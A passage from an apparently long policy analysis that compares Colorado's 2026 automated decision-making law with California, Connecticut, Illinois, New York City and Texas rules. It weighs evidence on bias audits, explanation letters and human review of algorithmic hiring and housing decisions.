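Colorado's ADMT Act covers more businesses and more kinds of decisions than most state laws on automated decisions, but it requires less preventive work than some of them. California makes many businesses assess a tool's risks before they use it, and New York City requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools, but Colorado requires neither. Colorado does more than most states for people who are refused, because the business must send them an explanation even if they don't ask for one.

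California's rules are the closest to Colorado's. Both use the term "automated decision-making technology", and both require businesses to comply from January 1, 2027.

### When a person makes the decision

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who approves whatever the software recommends does not meet this test, so her employer is using a covered tool.

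Colorado's "materially influence" test has no such exception for decisions a person makes. If a landlord properly weighs an applicant's score against other evidence and rejects her, California's rules do not apply, but in Colorado the landlord may owe her an explanation.

California's and Colorado's rules were once more alike. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered tools that substantially facilitate human decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the AI industry, and the final version was narrower, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. StateScoop reports that pressure from Newsom and industry groups also led the agency to remove every reference to artificial intelligence. Colorado's new law also avoids the term.

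California also exempts many small businesses. Zweifel-Keegan explains that its rules apply only to a company that meets at least one of three thresholds:

- annual revenue above roughly $28 million;
- personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year;
- more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

Colorado has no such thresholds, but the small property company that refused Ana would probably fall below all three of California's, so she would have had no rights under these rules if she had applied for an apartment in Sacramento.

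Colorado and California both cover lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, and Colorado also covers insurance and essential government services. But California includes independent contractors, whom Colorado's act generally leaves out.

### Opting out or asking for a review

California requires a much more detailed notice before the decision than Colorado does. The notice must state the tool's specific purpose, explain in plain language how the tool works, and list the categories of personal information that affect its output. In Colorado, a landlord, for example, can post a link that says only that she uses a covered tool and tells people how to find out more.

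Californians can then opt out, and the business must make the decision without the tool. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business must stop within fifteen business days. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who must consider whatever they submit and can overturn the decision. Colorado requires a review only to the extent commercially reasonable, but California's appeal has no such limit.

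The opt-out could have helped Ana more than any review if her landlord had been large enough. She could have asked on March 1, while the apartment was still empty, for a decision made without the score. An appeal, like Colorado's review, might have come after someone else had moved in. However, the business chooses whether to offer the opt-out or an appeal, and the rules do not require the alternative process to be as fast as the software.

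Job applicants may get less protection in California. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess their ability to do the job, the tool works for that purpose, and it does not unlawfully discriminate. The last condition gives employers a reason to test their tools for discrimination, since the exception will be hard to rely on if they never have.

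Californians also get an explanation only if they ask for one. The business must then describe the tool's logic, the output it produced about them and how it used that output. Unlike Colorado's, this right also covers people the business approved. But a rejected renter who has never heard of the right is unlikely to use it, so Colorado's automatic letter will probably reach more of the people who need an explanation.

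### California's risk assessments

California requires risk assessments similar to the impact assessments that Colorado dropped. Before using a covered tool for a significant decision, a business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits. It must document the tool's logic, assumptions and limitations, how it will use the output, and any safeguards. Someone with authority to help decide whether to use the tool must approve the assessment. The business must review the assessment at least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change that makes the risks worse. Businesses that were already using a tool when the regulations took effect have until the end of 2027 to complete their first assessment.

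Businesses send the California Privacy Protection Agency basic information about these assessments, such as how many they have done, and an executive attests under penalty of perjury that the submission is true. Businesses must provide the full reports only if the agency or the state attorney general demands them, and then have thirty days to do so.

Colorado's 2024 Act required deployers to analyze the risk of discrimination. California's rules require businesses to identify harms to privacy, and list unlawful discrimination among the harms a business "may consider", along with financial loss, physical danger and emotional distress. A landlord could therefore complete a California assessment with less attention to race than the 2024 Act required. The stated goal of the California rules is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but they do not expressly forbid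 a business from going ahead with such processing.

Keeping a person involved in decisions does not always remove this duty. A business must also assess its processing of sensitive information, such as immigration status, with limited exceptions for employers. The same applies if it systematically observes job applicants or employees and uses software to infer their abilities.

### One lender in two states

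Suppose an online lender with $60 million in annual revenue takes personal loan applications from both states. Its software rejects everyone who scores below 620, and no person looks at the applications. Both sets of rules seem to apply, because lending is on both states' lists and the software replaces human judgment.

California's rules on automated decisions may not cover many lending decisions in practice. According to Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-Making Technology Regulations*, California's privacy law exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. Lending decisions based on that information are therefore outside the state's rules. Colorado's law has only a narrower protection, under which nobody has to disclose information in a way that would violate the federal act. A lender must therefore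 tell a rejected applicant in Denver what part the software played, while an applicant in Los Angeles may get only the letter that federal credit law requires.

The exemption does not normally help with hiring, because a job applicant is not asking the lender for a financial service.

| The lender's practice | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone refuses a loan, using data under the federal privacy act | Exempt | Covered |
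| Software alone refuses a loan, using only other data | Covered | Covered |
| A loan officer weighs the score with other evidence | Not covered | Covered if the score materially influences the decision |
| Software alone rejects a job applicant | Covered | Covered |
| A lender below California's three thresholds does any of these | Exempt | Size makes no difference |

The lender cannot rely only on its California procedures in Colorado. If it added a loan officer who properly reviewed each file, California's rules would no longer apply, but the lender might still owe explanations to people in Colorado.

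### Hiring laws in Connecticut, Illinois and New York City

State senator James Maroney, who had worked with Rodriguez on matching bills in 2024, authored Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 (LexBlog, 2026), which was signed on May 27, 2026. His broad 2025 AI bill passed the state senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. The new law's rules on automated decisions cover only employment, so it is narrower than Colorado's (Proskauer, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026).

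Connecticut's SB 5 will require employers to tell applicants and employees an automated decision tool's trade name and purpose, the categories and sources of personal data, and how the tool will assess those data, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026). Colorado doesn't require any of this in its notice before a decision. Connecticut's requirements apply from October 1, 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026), and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Businesses may get sixty days to correct violations, but only until the end of 2027, three months after the notices begin.

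The law does not require bias audits or risk assessments, but it lets courts and the state's human-rights commission consider an employer's anti-bias testing when evaluating a discrimination claim. Colorado's ADMT Act has no such provision, although an employer there could still try to use its tests as evidence.

Accounts differ on what Connecticut's law requires after a rejection. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* (2026) lists explanations, correction rights and an appeal with human review where technically feasible, which would make the law resemble Colorado's 2024 Act. The Future of Privacy Forum describes only the notices.

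Illinois regulates employers' use of AI through its civil-rights law, the Illinois Human Rights Act. Since January 1, 2026, the act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Employers may not use zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups, and they must tell workers that they use AI for these decisions. Workers can pursue discrimination claims themselves, but the AI provisions do not entitle them to an explanation of why the software rated them poorly.

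New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, comparing results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Colorado's notices do not include such a comparison, but researchers have found that few New York employers post their audits.

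### Texas and the bills that failed

Texas first considered a bill that resembled Colorado's 2024 Act but passed a much lighter law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Act, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. A claim like Louis's, which depended on unequal results, would therefore fail under this law, though other discrimination laws still apply. The Texas attorney general enforces the Act and must give businesses sixty days to correct a violation. Private businesses generally do not have to assess their tools or explain refusals.

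Virginia's legislature passed a bill closely resembling Colorado's 2024 Act in early 2025. House Bill 2094 would have required risk-management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden the AI industry and that existing laws already protected people.

In 2024, Polis worried about Colorado acting before other states. Other states did not follow, so by the time Colorado replaced its law, a company could not spread the cost of an impact assessment across several states with the same requirement.

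### Powerful models and single-purpose laws

Some states regulate the developers of the most capable models instead of the businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks by requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Connecticut borrowed some of their definitions but only protects employees who report dangers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

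A tenant-screening score will not normally come anywhere near these thresholds.

Other laws address one use of AI at a time. The Future of Privacy Forum lists New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia among the states with rules for companion chatbots. Connecticut now has such rules too, and it also requires employers to disclose whether mass layoffs are related to their use of AI.

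#### Colorado's other 2026 laws

Colorado passed three laws of this kind alongside the ADMT Act. The chatbot law, HB 26-1263, requires companies to estimate users' ages, disclose that the service is AI, and give minors and parents control over privacy and account settings. It also restricts sexual content and simulated emotional dependence for minors, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* (2026). Most of these duties begin on January 1, 2027, and annual reporting follows in July.

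HB 26-1139 partly fills a gap in the ADMT Act, which treats many insurers as compliant and exempts most health plans from its ordinary duties. Vivek (2026), in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that HB 26-1139 sets requirements for health insurers that use AI in *utilization review*, the process of deciding whether a treatment is necessary and therefore covered. It also bars insurers and public programs from paying for psychotherapy conducted by AI. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A separate law, HB 26-1195, restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy and took effect on August 12, 2026.

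Polis vetoed a fourth bill, HB 26-1210, which would have prohibited businesses, with some exceptions, from using surveillance data to set prices or wages for individuals. The ADMT Act does not cover ordinary shopping, so it gives no rights to a customer who pays more for groceries because of an algorithm.

### Are state laws moving apart?

The CHRO Association's *Connecticut’s New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice* (2026), written for heads of human resources, calls state laws on AI in employment an "increasingly inconsistent" patchwork. The texts of the laws support part of this complaint, but no published study appears to have measured whether the inconsistency is growing or what it costs.

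Colorado's and California's definitions are becoming more alike. Both states exclude the same fourteen kinds of ordinary software, from firewalls to spreadsheets, though with different conditions. Colorado's August draft rules also define financial services using the same five items as California's definition. The two states look for similar evidence of human judgment. For example, a lender can keep records showing that a qualified loan officer reviewed information besides the software's score and had authority to change the result. In California, those records would help show that the software did not replace her judgment, and in Colorado they could help rebut the presumption that the score influenced her.

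A chatbot operator could also use a permanent AI label to satisfy both Connecticut's disclosure rule and Colorado's draft rule for minors. Connecticut lets a companion chatbot's operator either display a permanent AI label or repeat the disclosure at least hourly for minors. Colorado's August draft would require a continuously visible label for minors on screen-based services, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026).

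The duties in automated decisions differ much more:

| Law | Decisions | Assessment or audit | Explanation after refusal | Opt-out or human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Seven areas | None | Automatic | Review if commercially reasonable |
| California | Five areas | Risk assessment | On request | Either, with exceptions |
| Connecticut | Employment | None | Accounts differ | Accounts differ |
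| Illinois | Employment | None | None | None |
| New York City | Hiring and promotion | Independent bias audit | None | None |
| Texas | Intentional discrimination using AI | None | None | None |

An employer that hires in Denver, Los Angeles and New York cannot use one state's procedures everywhere. The letters Colorado requires do not satisfy California's risk assessment or New York's audit, and a rejected applicant in Denver cannot learn from an audit why she lost the job. But the employer can meet all of these requirements at once. Illinois and Texas apply different tests for discrimination, and an employer can satisfy both by following the stricter one. Employers therefore have a stronger complaint about paperwork than about conflicting requirements. For a small employer, working out which laws apply may be a large part of the cost of compliance.

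No state appears to have copied SB 26-189. Connecticut's law is the most similar, since it also relies on notices and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. But Governor Lamont signed it only thirteen days after Governor Polis signed Colorado's, and the Future of Privacy Forum traces Connecticut's employment rules to California's regulations, Colorado's 2024 Act and New York City's law. Most state legislatures had finished or nearly finished their 2026 sessions by then, so 2027 will be their first real chance to borrow from Colorado's new law.

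## Does the new law protect people less than the old one?

On paper, the new law mostly does protect people less. The ADMT Act removed the duty to prevent discrimination and weakened several of the rights it kept. It added a standard for human reviewers and a thirty-day deadline for explanations, but these are smaller changes. Even Senator Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, described the new one as "no testing, no requirements", according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). It is less clear how much the old duties would have achieved in practice, and evidence from elsewhere suggests that neither approach works very well.

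### The case against the rewrite

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who advises on policy at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, thinks legislators should have kept the impact assessments. An assessment can find bias before someone is refused a loan or medical care, while a letter comes after the refusal. She sympathized with small companies and said that assessments "might be burdensome, but that doesn't mean they're not good", according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

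Rodriguez had tried privately to bring the assessments back, in a form that would have given some legal protection to companies that completed them. He said venture capitalists and start-ups objected most. He gave up because the change could have broken the working group's deal.

Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said the new law "puts it more on the individual" to deal with a bad decision. Suppose a landlord refuses twenty applicants and sends each one an accurate letter citing her credit score. Each applicant can check her own file, but none can see that fifteen of the twenty are Black, or how many white applicants with similar records got apartments. This is the critics' best argument because better letters would not solve the problem.

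EPIC and two other consumer groups write in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a vague letter can be "just as useless to a consumer as no disclosure at all".

Some businesses in Colorado still have to look for risks in advance. As EPIC points out, the Colorado Privacy Act requires data protection assessments, which the attorney general can demand to see. But that act doesn't cover employees, job applicants, or businesses that handle data on few people, so the gap in protection is widest in hiring and among small landlords. EPIC asked the attorney general to require risk assessments for all covered tools, but such a rule would have been easy to challenge because legislators had just removed a similar requirement.

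Other critics focus on enforcement. Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, told senators that the attorney general's office is "not resourced for the massive scale of violations" he expects, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). His concern about resources is reasonable, since the legislature paid for no new investigators. He also wanted individuals to be able to sue, which they could not do under the 2024 Act either.

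The sixty days businesses get to correct a violation are new. Jade Kelly, president of a Communications Workers of America local, said they strip workers of one of their main protections. Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network called them a "critical Band-Aid" for companies adjusting to the law and wanted them to continue after 2030. EPIC argues that the attorney general should rarely consider a violation curable, because by the time a business corrects it, somebody else has the job or the apartment. A correction does come too late to undo the refusal, but a landlord normally violates the ADMT Act by failing to explain the refusal, and a late letter fixes at least some of that.

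### The case for the rewrite

Defenders of the new law argue first that the old duties could not have worked. Weiser warned senators in 2025 of the 2024 Act's "unintended and problematic consequences". Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce told the committee in May 2026, "We found the balance that addresses the interests of businesses and consumers". The Sum & Substance reported that groups speaking for hospitals, educators, and low-income and disabled people also called the new framework more workable.

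This support from groups outside business deserves some weight, because disabled and low-income people have a lot to lose from a bad screening tool. But it came at the end of a negotiation. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, a member of the working group, defended the bill as a compromise with concessions on all sides and warned legislators not to change it. Someone can take that position and still think the old law was better. No one ever enforced the old law's duties, so there is also no record of businesses trying and failing to meet them.

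Defenders also point out that discrimination remains illegal. That makes the rewrite less worrying, but it isn't a reason to prefer the new law, because discrimination was just as illegal under the 2024 Act. The law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, describes the new law as "purely" about notice and disclosure. That is a fair description of the new duties, but not of the section on liability.

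Jim Samuel, who studies AI at Rutgers University, supports the new approach for a different reason. He thinks data will always be biased because people are, and that adjusting it would have unintended effects, so he considers transparency the best remedy. If a lender turned him down, he said, he would "need to have an explanation for why".

The 2024 Act would have given him one. When the legislature passed it, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports praised its rights to explanation, correction and appeal in *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*. Samuel has made a good case for keeping those rights, but they don't conflict with assessments. His worry about adjusting data applies to only one way of fixing a problem. A landlord whose assessment showed that a score treated voucher holders unfairly could have stopped using the score without changing the data.

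The new law's defenders also argue that a modest law that takes effect may help more people than an ambitious one that legislators keep postponing. "We still have consumer protections," Rodriguez said after the final vote, though "not as much as I would have liked" (Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026)). Hall compared the 2024 Act to walking and the new law to crawling, but added that Colorado was still moving forward.

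This argument looks weaker now than it did in May. The court order in xAI's lawsuit also covers the ADMT Act, so the attorney general probably won't be able to enforce the new law when it takes effect in January. The new law is still more likely than the old one to survive the lawsuit. EPIC, which dislikes the rewrite, acknowledged that removing the disputed provisions might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Rodriguez's decision is easier to defend if the choice in 2026 was between explanations that courts would probably uphold and assessments they might have struck down.

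Some supporters expect to strengthen the law later. Representative Bacon called it "a good starting place". The Future of Privacy Forum thinks further changes to the statute are unlikely, because Rodriguez is retiring and nobody else in a similar position has taken up the subject.

### Bias audits in New York

The closest thing to a trial of the testing that Colorado dropped is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of some hiring tools. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the documents that employers must publish. Of 391 employers, 18 (5 percent) had posted audits and 13 (3 percent) had posted the required notices.

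The researchers argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether about 95 percent of the employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them may need an audit. Some of the 391 may have had no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. Others may have done an audit, disliked the result and not published it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

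Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting audits that employers had published. They collected 116 from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software needs an audit.

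The audits compare how often different groups succeed. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96 percent of the ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

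It might also mean that the audits missed something. Gerchick and colleagues found that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8 once these applicants were accounted for. For example, suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.84. Another 60 applicants do not state their sex, and 10 of them advance. If all 60 are women, then 52 of 160 women advance, and the ratio drops to 0.65. That is an extreme assumption, but a reader of the published audit could not rule it out.

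For tools that give scores, the city requires auditors to report how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent learns little from this, because two groups can score above the median at the same rate but reach the top 5 percent at very different rates.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the city had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of twelve test calls about the law reached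 the right place. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a software vendor's blog post. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

New York's experience suggests that both of Colorado's laws may be hard to enforce. Colorado's attorney general also expects to rely largely on complaints, and New York received only two in two years. As in New York, deployers first decide for themselves whether a tool mattered enough for the law to apply. Colorado's test is broader, and its maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation is much higher than the city's $1,500 per violation per day, unless the violation is a long one. Both differences should encourage compliance. But Colorado's explanations go privately to the people refused, so researchers will not be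 able to collect data on them from websites, as Wright's students did in New York.

### Will people read the notices and use their rights?

Consumer Reports concluded in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits. It worked with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute on what seems to be the same New York investigation.

That counts against Colorado's notice before a decision, which can be a link beside an application form. It is much weaker evidence about the letter after a refusal, because a rejected renter does not have to search for the letter and has an obvious reason to read it, which is to find out why the landlord turned her down.

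An explanation's usefulness to an applicant depends on what it contains. In her comment on the draft rules, published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill gives the example of an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information", which leaves the applicant nothing to investigate. If the employer explains that it wanted twelve months of relevant experience and that its records show four, the applicant can object that the records are wrong or that the employer overlooked a job.

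There seem to be no good figures on how many people would ask for a correction or a review, or how many would win. Gedye said in 2024 that the real measure of Colorado's first law would be "whether consumers can easily make use of their new rights". The same measure applies to the second law, but nobody can assess this until people have been receiving letters for a year or two.

### Can a human reviewer correct a biased score?

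There is more evidence on human review, though most of it concerns first decisions rather than appeals. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models, cites an experiment in which people choosing job candidates without help picked different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI gave them recommendations, they chose the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time. The result shows that people who are fair on their own can follow a biased tool's recommendations.

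Research on a real recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares lists of candidates that recruiters found by searching a database, lists that an AI produced, and lists made using both methods. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. The setting is closer to real hiring than an experiment is, but recruiters who deliberate more may also differ in other ways, and the research covers only gender.

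A Colorado reviewer's situation will fall between these two. She must look at the relevant evidence, and the adopted rules forbid AI from assisting her, but she will usually know the score and that a colleague has already acted on it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruiting software, warns that reviewers can become anchored to a model's score, and that human oversight means little unless people have enough time, authority and information to correct the system. Colorado's statute requires that reviewers have the authority and information but sets no minimum time for a review. A landlord who wanted a fair review could have the reviewer read the applicant's evidence before she sees the score.

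Overruling a tool does not always improve the decision either. The same review cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms, which found that hires were worse on average where managers appeared to overrule the tool more often. This is a reason to doubt that human judgment is reliably better, but the study measured how well the hires turned out, not whether the process was fair, so a manager's exception could still have corrected an injustice.

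Which decisions people review matters, as well as how well they review them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests an audit that looks for individual decisions that would have come out differently if the applicant had belonged to another group. When people reviewed a random 5 percent of decisions, they found 6 percent of the candidates harmed by bias. When the audit chose the same number of decisions, they found 55 percent. If a tool made 1,000 decisions and harmed 40 people, reviewing 50 random decisions would find two or three of them, while reviewing 50 chosen by the audit would find about 22.

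The study used public datasets rather than an employer's live decisions, and a setting that worked on one dataset worked poorly on another. Requests for review in Colorado will not be random. Mary Louis knew she had a voucher, and people with a specific complaint like hers are more likely than average to have been treated badly. But people cannot report bias they have no way to see. The result suggests that human review works much better when someone has already tested the tool, and the new law kept the review but dropped the testing.

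### Would the old assessments have done better?

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether impact assessments reduce discrimination. Rosenblat's argument that they can prevent it is plausible, but it only describes how they are supposed to work. The closest substitute is evidence from New York's audits, which differ from Colorado's old assessments. Some of the differences suggest that the assessments would have worked better than the audits, and others suggest that they would have worked worse.

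The assessments required by Colorado's old law would probably have been less rigorous than New York's audits. New York requires an independent auditor, prescribed statistics and a public summary, and its audits still had serious gaps. Colorado landlords could have written their own assessments, chosen their own methods and kept the results private unless the attorney general asked for them.

New York City requires employers to report a bad audit result but not to act on it. Colorado's assessments supported a duty of reasonable care, so a landlord who found a problem and ignored it would have given the attorney general evidence to use against the landlord. The 2024 Act also covered age and disability, which New York's audits leave out.

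Businesses may also have reasons to avoid research that might expose them to lawsuits, a practice Wright and colleagues describe as "deliberate ignorance". They calculate that an employer who ignored New York's law all year would face a theoretical maximum of $547,500 in penalties, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Unlike the ADMT Act, Colorado's 2024 Act gave companies a reason to do this research despite the risk.

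The comparison depends on how often assessments would have led businesses to fix a problem and how often rejected people will ask for a review and win. Nobody knows either rate. Suppose a landlord uses a score that ignores housing vouchers and wrongly rejects 100 renters in a year. If ten of them ask for a review and six win, the letters have helped six people. An assessment that led the landlord to fix the score would have helped all 100. But if only one landlord in twenty would have done a careful assessment and acted on it, assessments would have helped an average of five people per landlord, about the same as the letters.

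Letters should be better than assessments at catching isolated mistakes, such as another woman's eviction in Ana's file, because a study of the whole system would probably miss them. Assessments are better at finding patterns. The 2024 Act required both, so weak evidence for assessments doesn't show that people are as well protected without them. If most businesses would have treated the assessments as paperwork, however, the loss is smaller than critics suggest.

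Two proposals from the 2026 debate would have restored some testing. Serena Oduro of Data & Society asked legislators to require developers and deployers to conduct annual audits and report the results. Rodriguez suggested protecting companies that completed assessments, which would have been easier on start-ups if the assessments were voluntary. But New York's audit law gave employers wide discretion to decide whether it applied to them, and only 18 of 391 posted an audit. A voluntary system in Colorado would have needed a valuable reward to get a higher share of companies to take part, and those that expected bad results would have had the least reason to do so.
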